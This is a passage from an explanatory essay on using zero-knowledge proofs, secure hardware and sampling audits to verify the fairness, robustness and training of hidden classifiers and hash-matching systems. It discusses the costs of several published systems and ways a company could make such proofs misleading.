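*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) applies this to networks that make decisions about people, such as whether they are likely to repay a loan. A company proves to a customer that its answer would stay the same if, say, the customer's gender were different and their other details changed by up to a certain distance. For any fixed gender this is ordinary robustness, so the system calculates a certified radius for each gender and reports the smaller one.

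A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat sides, and inside each region it is a simple linear formula. In the two-number network from earlier, a comment at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2 is 0.21 and 0.49 away from the lines where a ReLU switches on or off. It is 0.16 away from the line where z falls to the threshold of 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.16. If a ReLU line had been nearest, the search would have crossed it, measured the distances to the sides of the next region and continued from the nearest side it hadn't yet examined.

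The company has to prove five things about this search:

1. The starting region contains the customer's data and belongs to the committed network.
2. The distances are correct. The system measures to the whole line or plane on which a side lies, which is easier to prove and can only make the radius too small.
3. Each new region shares the crossed side with the previous one, and exactly one ReLU differs between them.
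4. The search ended at a side where the answer changes, and not earlier or later.
5. The search always chose the nearest remaining side.

It also proves that it reported the smallest radius and gave the customer the committed network's answer.

The networks had two hidden layers with 6 to 10 neurons in total. A proof took 1.17 to 4.90 minutes per customer on average, depending on the network and the data, and checking it took seconds. In the fastest case, the proof was 43.5 KB. The number of regions can double with each added neuron, so the method can't handle much larger networks. The proof also leaks how many sides the search crossed.

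For large models, Yadav and colleagues suggest proving only the final layers. The drawback, as Kezins and colleagues' guardrail study shows, is that nobody knows which texts fall in the proved region.

### Larger models

In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) replaced the exact search with linear relaxations. Their system, PANDA, also saves work by letting the company look for good bounding lines in private and prove only that they are valid. For example, if the input to a ReLU lies between −0.1 and 0.5, the company proves that the upper line meets the graph at both ends of that interval. It also proves that the slope a of the lower line satisfies a(a − 1) = 0, which is true only when a is 0 or 1.

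PANDA's largest networks recognise handwritten digits and have 2.9 million parameters. With ReLUs, a proof for one image took 226 seconds to produce and about 10 seconds to check, and was 17 MB. Calculating the same bounds without secrecy takes less than half a second. The proof timings come from versions that don't yet hide everything, though Zhong and colleagues expect full secrecy to increase them by only a small constant factor. The proofs apply to a copy of the network with rounded numbers. Tests suggest that the original is equally robust, but this hasn't been proved.

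Proofs about larger models are feasible when the claim is simpler. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proved a bound on the fairness of a hidden network with 47 million parameters. Other systems prove only that a model calculated its answer correctly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one of them, zkLLM, on the language model Llama-2-7B. *Sable* (2026) does this for a model with 32 billion parameters, but doesn't yet hide the weights.

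| Work | What the proof shows | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Fairness for one customer | About 100 | 1 to 5 minutes |
| Zhong and colleagues | Robustness at one input | 2.9 million | Under 6 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | A bound on fairness | 47 million | 343 seconds |
| zkLLM | A correct answer | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| *Sable* | A correct answer, without secrecy | 32 billion | About 15 to 24 milliseconds per token |

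*Sable* also cites FlashProve, which hides the weights of a much larger model and runs at a similar speed per parameter in use. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called such proofs prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, but that now looks too pessimistic.

A classifier's correct answer on one text doesn't show that it would give the same answer on altered versions. But some robustness guarantees can be obtained just by running the model. For erase-and-check, a company would only have to prove a hidden filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, without calculating any bounds. At zkLLM's speed, one proof for each of the 520 harmful prompts in Kumar and colleagues' test would take about 56 hours. A smoothing certificate for a single text, based on 1,000 random copies, would take four and a half days, and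 someone other than the company would have to choose the copies.

Nobody appears to have published a zero-knowledge robustness proof for a harmful-content classifier. The closest work is by Zhong and colleagues, whose proofs for the two small safeNLP networks took 20 to 23 seconds each. Like earlier proofs about these networks, they don't cover the language model that produces the sentence vectors.

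### Hiding the training data too

An auditor may also want to know what a classifier learned from. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) present ZkAudit, which hides the training data and the weights. The company commits to both and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Outsiders can then request any calculation on the data and weights, and the company publishes the result with a proof.

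The team tested ZkAudit on image classifiers and a small film recommender. One audit checked whether the recommender ranked a film suspiciously low by comparing it with a random sample of others. Estimating the film's position to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, and getting within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. Proving how a model was trained is much more expensive. An audit that required two training runs, to see how a change would affect recommendations, cost $8,456.

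For a harmful-content classifier, the calculation could be recall on a labelled test set. In another audit, which cost $108, the team checked whether any training image resembled a copyright holder's work. The same kind of check could show whether a guardrail's developer had trained it on the test questions, as Young suspected of several public guardrails.

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against manipulated training data. Language models are also far larger than the models in these tests. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports training-related proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but its proving time of about two minutes is for a challenge of 512 tokens.

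### A hidden list of illegal images

With image matching, the main secret is the list of hashes. Private hash matching lets a service compare users' photos with the list without showing users the list or learning about photos that don't match. It builds on private set intersection, which Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes as a way for two parties to learn which items their sets share and nothing else. Apple's abandoned CSAM detection plan used this method. Because the list is secret, users can't tell whether it contains only abuse images or whether a government has added something else, such as a protest poster.

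Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three checks for the public:

- Users can confirm that outside groups have approved the list. If groups in several countries all had to approve it, one government couldn't add a picture on its own.
- The service can prove that a particular lawful picture isn't on the list. This helps only with pictures that somebody thinks to ask about.
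- Users eventually find out if one of their photos caused a false match.

Scheffler and colleagues argue that technology alone can't fully establish trust in the list or the software. The public still has to trust that the approving groups judged the pictures correctly and that the system does what its designers describe. *Crypto in Context* similarly observes that few people questioned the security proofs for Apple's plan, but critics still objected to the system itself.

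These checks also don't show whether an altered copy would still match. A robustness proof for a hidden hash network looks conceivable, since the CertPHash network for photographs is about as large as PANDA's largest networks. But PANDA publishes the input along with the proof, and here the input would be an abuse image. Zhong and colleagues describe another system that hides both the input and the model, but it assumes the company follows the protocol, which an auditor can't take for granted.

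### Simpler ways to check

An auditor who works on the company's own machines can run any verifier or attack on a model of any size. The public then has to trust the auditor, as it already does with the audits that EU law requires. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that suitable auditors are hard to find, because they need rare expertise, strong security and the trust of both sides.

Secure hardware reduces this dependence. It is a part of a processor that shields a calculation from the rest of the computer and signs a statement identifying the program and model that ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes "attestable audits", in which outsiders use such statements to confirm that a safety test used a particular model and that nobody changed the results. The outsiders have to trust the hardware and its maker. *Show Me You Comply... Without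 Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which people will trust only cryptography, and secure hardware where they are willing to trust the chip. For a guardrail with billions of parameters, secure hardware is probably more practical today, because it can run the thousands of model calls that a smoothing certificate needs.

A secret test set stops developers from training on the questions, but it is no longer secret once the company runs them on its own servers. The company could also publish only its classifier's overall certified rate. That reveals very little, but without a proof or an auditor, people have to take the company's word for it.

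### What a valid proof can hide

If a company proves that half of a test set is certified, everyone also learns that the other half isn't. An evader doesn't learn which items those are, and some of them may be robust anyway. Proofs for single items reveal more, because the items a company leaves out are possible weaknesses. Even a count of certified items can reveal whether a particular item is certified if an auditor is allowed to choose the test sets. The auditor could submit the same set with and without that item and see whether the count changes.

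The choice of test set can also make a proof misleading. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a dishonest company can obtain a valid proof of over 99% accuracy for a model that scores under 30% on new data from the same source. They found six of nine earlier audit designs at least partly vulnerable to this. To prevent it, they propose that the company commit to its model before the auditor draws a fresh test set.

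Suppose a company claims that its classifier misses at most 10% of harmful posts. The auditor draws 10,000 new harmful posts and accepts the claim if the classifier misses no more than 12% of them. Luck and colleagues calculate that a classifier that really misses more than 14% has at most a 0.1% chance of passing. Every new audit needs another 10,000 labelled posts, because the company has seen the previous ones. The result applies only to posts from the same source as the sample, so it doesn't cover posts from people trying to evade the classifier.

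The specification has to be public in a form outsiders can understand, which is harder for text than for images. If the company keeps its word vectors secret, they can't tell which words a certified radius covers. The company could multiply all the vectors by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten. The classifier would behave as before, but every certified radius would be ten times as large.

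Users also need to know that the audited model is the one that classifies their posts. The company could attach a proof to each decision, but zkLLM is too slow for a busy platform to do this. The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds, but its proofs reveal some of the model's weights to the user.

Spot checks are more realistic. If the company commits to its decisions as it makes them, an auditor can later demand proofs for a random sample. If 1% of the decisions differ from what the audited model would have decided, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one, and the proofs would take about 32 hours with zkLLM. The commitment would have to include the threshold and the software that prepares the text, since changing either can change a decision. Each retrained version would need a new commitment and a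 new audit. With such commitments, Perspective's users, who got no version numbers, could at least have seen when the model changed.
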